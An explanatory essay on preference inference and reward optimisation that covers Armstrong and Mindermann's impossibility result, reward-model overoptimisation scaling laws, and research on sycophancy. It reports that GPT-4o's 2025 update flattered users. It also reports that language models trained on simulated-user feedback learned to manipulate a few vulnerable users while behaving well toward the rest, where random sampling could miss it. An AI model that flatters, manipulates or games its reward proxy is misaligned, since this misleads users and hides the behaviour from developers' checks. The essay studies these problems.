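Even if people's wants were settled, an analyst would still have to infer them from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning usually does this by assuming that people choose well, apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption.

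One model describes a person by two unknowns, a reward R and a planner p. The planner is the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

A passenger might let a packed bus go and wait 5 minutes for one with a free seat. If each minute of sitting has a penalty of 1 and each minute of waiting or standing has a penalty of 2, then for a 20-minute ride the total penalty is 40 for boarding the packed bus and 10 + 20 = 30 for waiting.

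| Explanation | Boarding | Waiting | How the passenger chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes standing and chooses well | −40 | −30 | Takes the higher value | Waits |
| Likes standing and chooses as badly as possible | +40 | +30 | Takes the lower value | Waits |

Watching the passenger for longer doesn't show which explanation is right, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same in every situation. If the next bus is 12 minutes away, the first row's value for waiting becomes −(24 + 20) = −44, against −40 for boarding, so that passenger boards. The second row's values become +44 for waiting and +40 for boarding, and that passenger also boards, because they choose the lower value. But an operator who accepted the second explanation would pack the buses as full as possible.

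The second explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not exclude it if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

Some useless explanations are simpler still. Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. "This person always does exactly this, and wants nothing" adds almost nothing to that program. They expect a sensible account to be longer, because it must also separate the person's wants from their mistakes. This part of their argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no agreed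 definition of a reasonable language.

McFadden's successful forecast for BART is not evidence against this result, because his model would have forecast the same number of riders if he had reversed every weight and assumed that commuters choose the worst option. A good forecast supports the model of behaviour, but interpreting its weights as what commuters want depends on assuming that they choose the best option.

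People interpret one another all the time, so the missing assumption can't be very unusual. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system should assume people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. That assumption rules out a passenger who always chooses badly, but allows for one who boards a packed bus because checking the next arrival seemed too much trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this approach would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach also doesn't refute their theorem, which shows only that some such assumption has to come from outside the data. It is often hard to choose between two reasonable assumptions, such as whether a passenger who waited disliked crowds or had misread the display.

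### Optimising a model of people's judgements

Even if people's ratings show what they want and a reward model predicts those ratings well, an agent that optimises the model can still do badly, because it will find answers unlike those the model learned from. Testing this with real people would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

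This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each of these. They could then compare the language model's score from the smaller reward model with its gold score, which the optimisation was meant to raise.

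They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. They measured how far each method moved the language model from where it began by d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n,

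d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The small model's score kept rising in both cases, while the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β determines how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of 1 for α and either 0.3 or 0.15 for β, the best-of-n formula gives these gold scores:

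| Answers to choose from | 1 | 4 | 40 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 0 | 0.80 | 1.65 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Gold score, β = 0.3 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Gold score, β = 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.24 | 1.54 | 1.66 |

With the larger β, picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking the best of four. Larger reward models had a smaller β in the experiments, so developers could optimise harder against them before the gold score fell. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results with up to 60,000.

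More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. The usual penalty for moving away from the original language model only had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce a higher gold score at any given distance from that model, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this may depend on their settings.

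Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those as well. Correcting for the tendency to reward long answers didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

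How much would more ratings help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the original model is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so beyond a certain point moving further from the original model gains nothing unless there are more comparisons to justify it.

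The logarithm and the square root make the gains from data very slow. Tests of the prediction used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. That 500-fold increase in data raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent, and doubling the data again would add less than 3 per cent. The formula fitted the best gold scores closely, but a plain logarithm did nearly as well, and for the smallest reward models the results didn't show which fitted better.

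In both gold-model experiments, the labels came from a model that was right by definition. Real judges can prefer an answer that only looks good, and neither experiment could detect that.

### Flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it believed that an extra reward based on users' ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

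OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went with the users' response.

Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Suppose judges choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60 per cent of the time. An accurate reward model will then score flattery higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original model flatters in 10 per cent of its answers, the formula for the best trained policy gives 14 per cent when τ, which limits movement away from the original, is 1, and 86 per cent when τ is 0.1. In the second case the trained model is rarely frank, even though judges preferred frankness 40 per cent of the time and the reward model made no error.

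Later measurements suggest the problem wasn't confined to one update. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

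The figures describe models from 2025, and developers have worked on the problem since. The experiments still matter beyond those models because participants gave higher ratings to the model that made them less willing to mend the relationship. Some may have wanted only reassurance, but a developer who took the ratings as a measure of good advice would have trained the model to give worse advice.

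### Systems that change what users want

Cheng's participants also changed their views during the study. An agent that maximises satisfaction can succeed by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and the satisfaction score may not show which happened.

Suppose passengers rate a bus service 6 out of 10 because they wait 20 minutes. The operator could raise the rating to 8 by running twice as many buses. It could also use its app to keep telling passengers that 20 minutes is excellent for a town of this size, until they believe it and rate the service 8. The second plan is much cheaper, and it is as good as the first if we judge by what passengers want afterwards, but the service is still a 6 by what they wanted at the start.

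Always using the earlier preferences would rule out the trick with the app, but it would also count against a teacher whose pupils come to love music they used to find dull. Using the later preferences would allow both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a system would need to distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence, and that nobody has an obvious way to do this. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. This test fits many cases of pressure and deception, but an agent can apply it only if it already knows people's standards.

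Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2 per cent of these users were easy to manipulate, the trained models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards the rest. Simulated users may be easier to read than real people, but the result suggests that good average behaviour can hide the manipulation of a few users. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed it.

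### Uncertainty, better questions and correction

Russell's proposal that a machine should stay unsure of what people want helps most where a reward model has little data. A developer can train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them score it highly. According to Aouad and colleagues, such methods can reduce the harm from over-optimisation. The methods work when the models make different mistakes. If all the models learned from judges who like flattery, they will all give flattering answers high scores with little uncertainty.

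When a person faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, there may be no fact for the agent to learn, so it is wrong to describe the agent as uncertain. The agent can still handle the choice well by returning the decision to the person, as an uncertain agent often would.

Asking users better questions helps more with the problems of inferring what they want from their behaviour. A platform could distinguish the two kinds of ten-item session by asking a small sample of users, at the end of a session, whether the session had been worth their time.

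LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language is necessary for aligning an AI system with what its users want. He compares the system to an estate agent acting for a homeowner. Such relationships go wrong largely because one side knows things that the other doesn't, and the more complicated the missing information, the richer the communication has to be. A passenger can explain in one sentence that they let the bus go because they were waiting for a friend, which an analyst might never work out from ticket data. LaCroix does not claim that language is sufficient. An answer is also behaviour, so a listener still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say and know their own reasons.

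The gold-model experiments give some support to correction by users. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that if developers divide the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds and collect fresh judgements before each, the gold score rises by βd ln k, or about 1.4βd with four rounds. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the researchers didn't test it. The extra rounds repair errors that appear when the model starts giving unfamiliar kinds of answers, because judges then see those answers, but they don't correct errors that the judges share.

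Users can also correct only what they notice and dislike. GPT-4o's flattery lasted only a few days because the change was sudden and people could compare it with the version they had used the week before. Someone whose assistant has always flattered them can't make that comparison, and Cheng's participants would have voted to keep the flattering model. A developer would learn more by waiting a month and asking both the participants and the people they had fallen out with whether they had made up.
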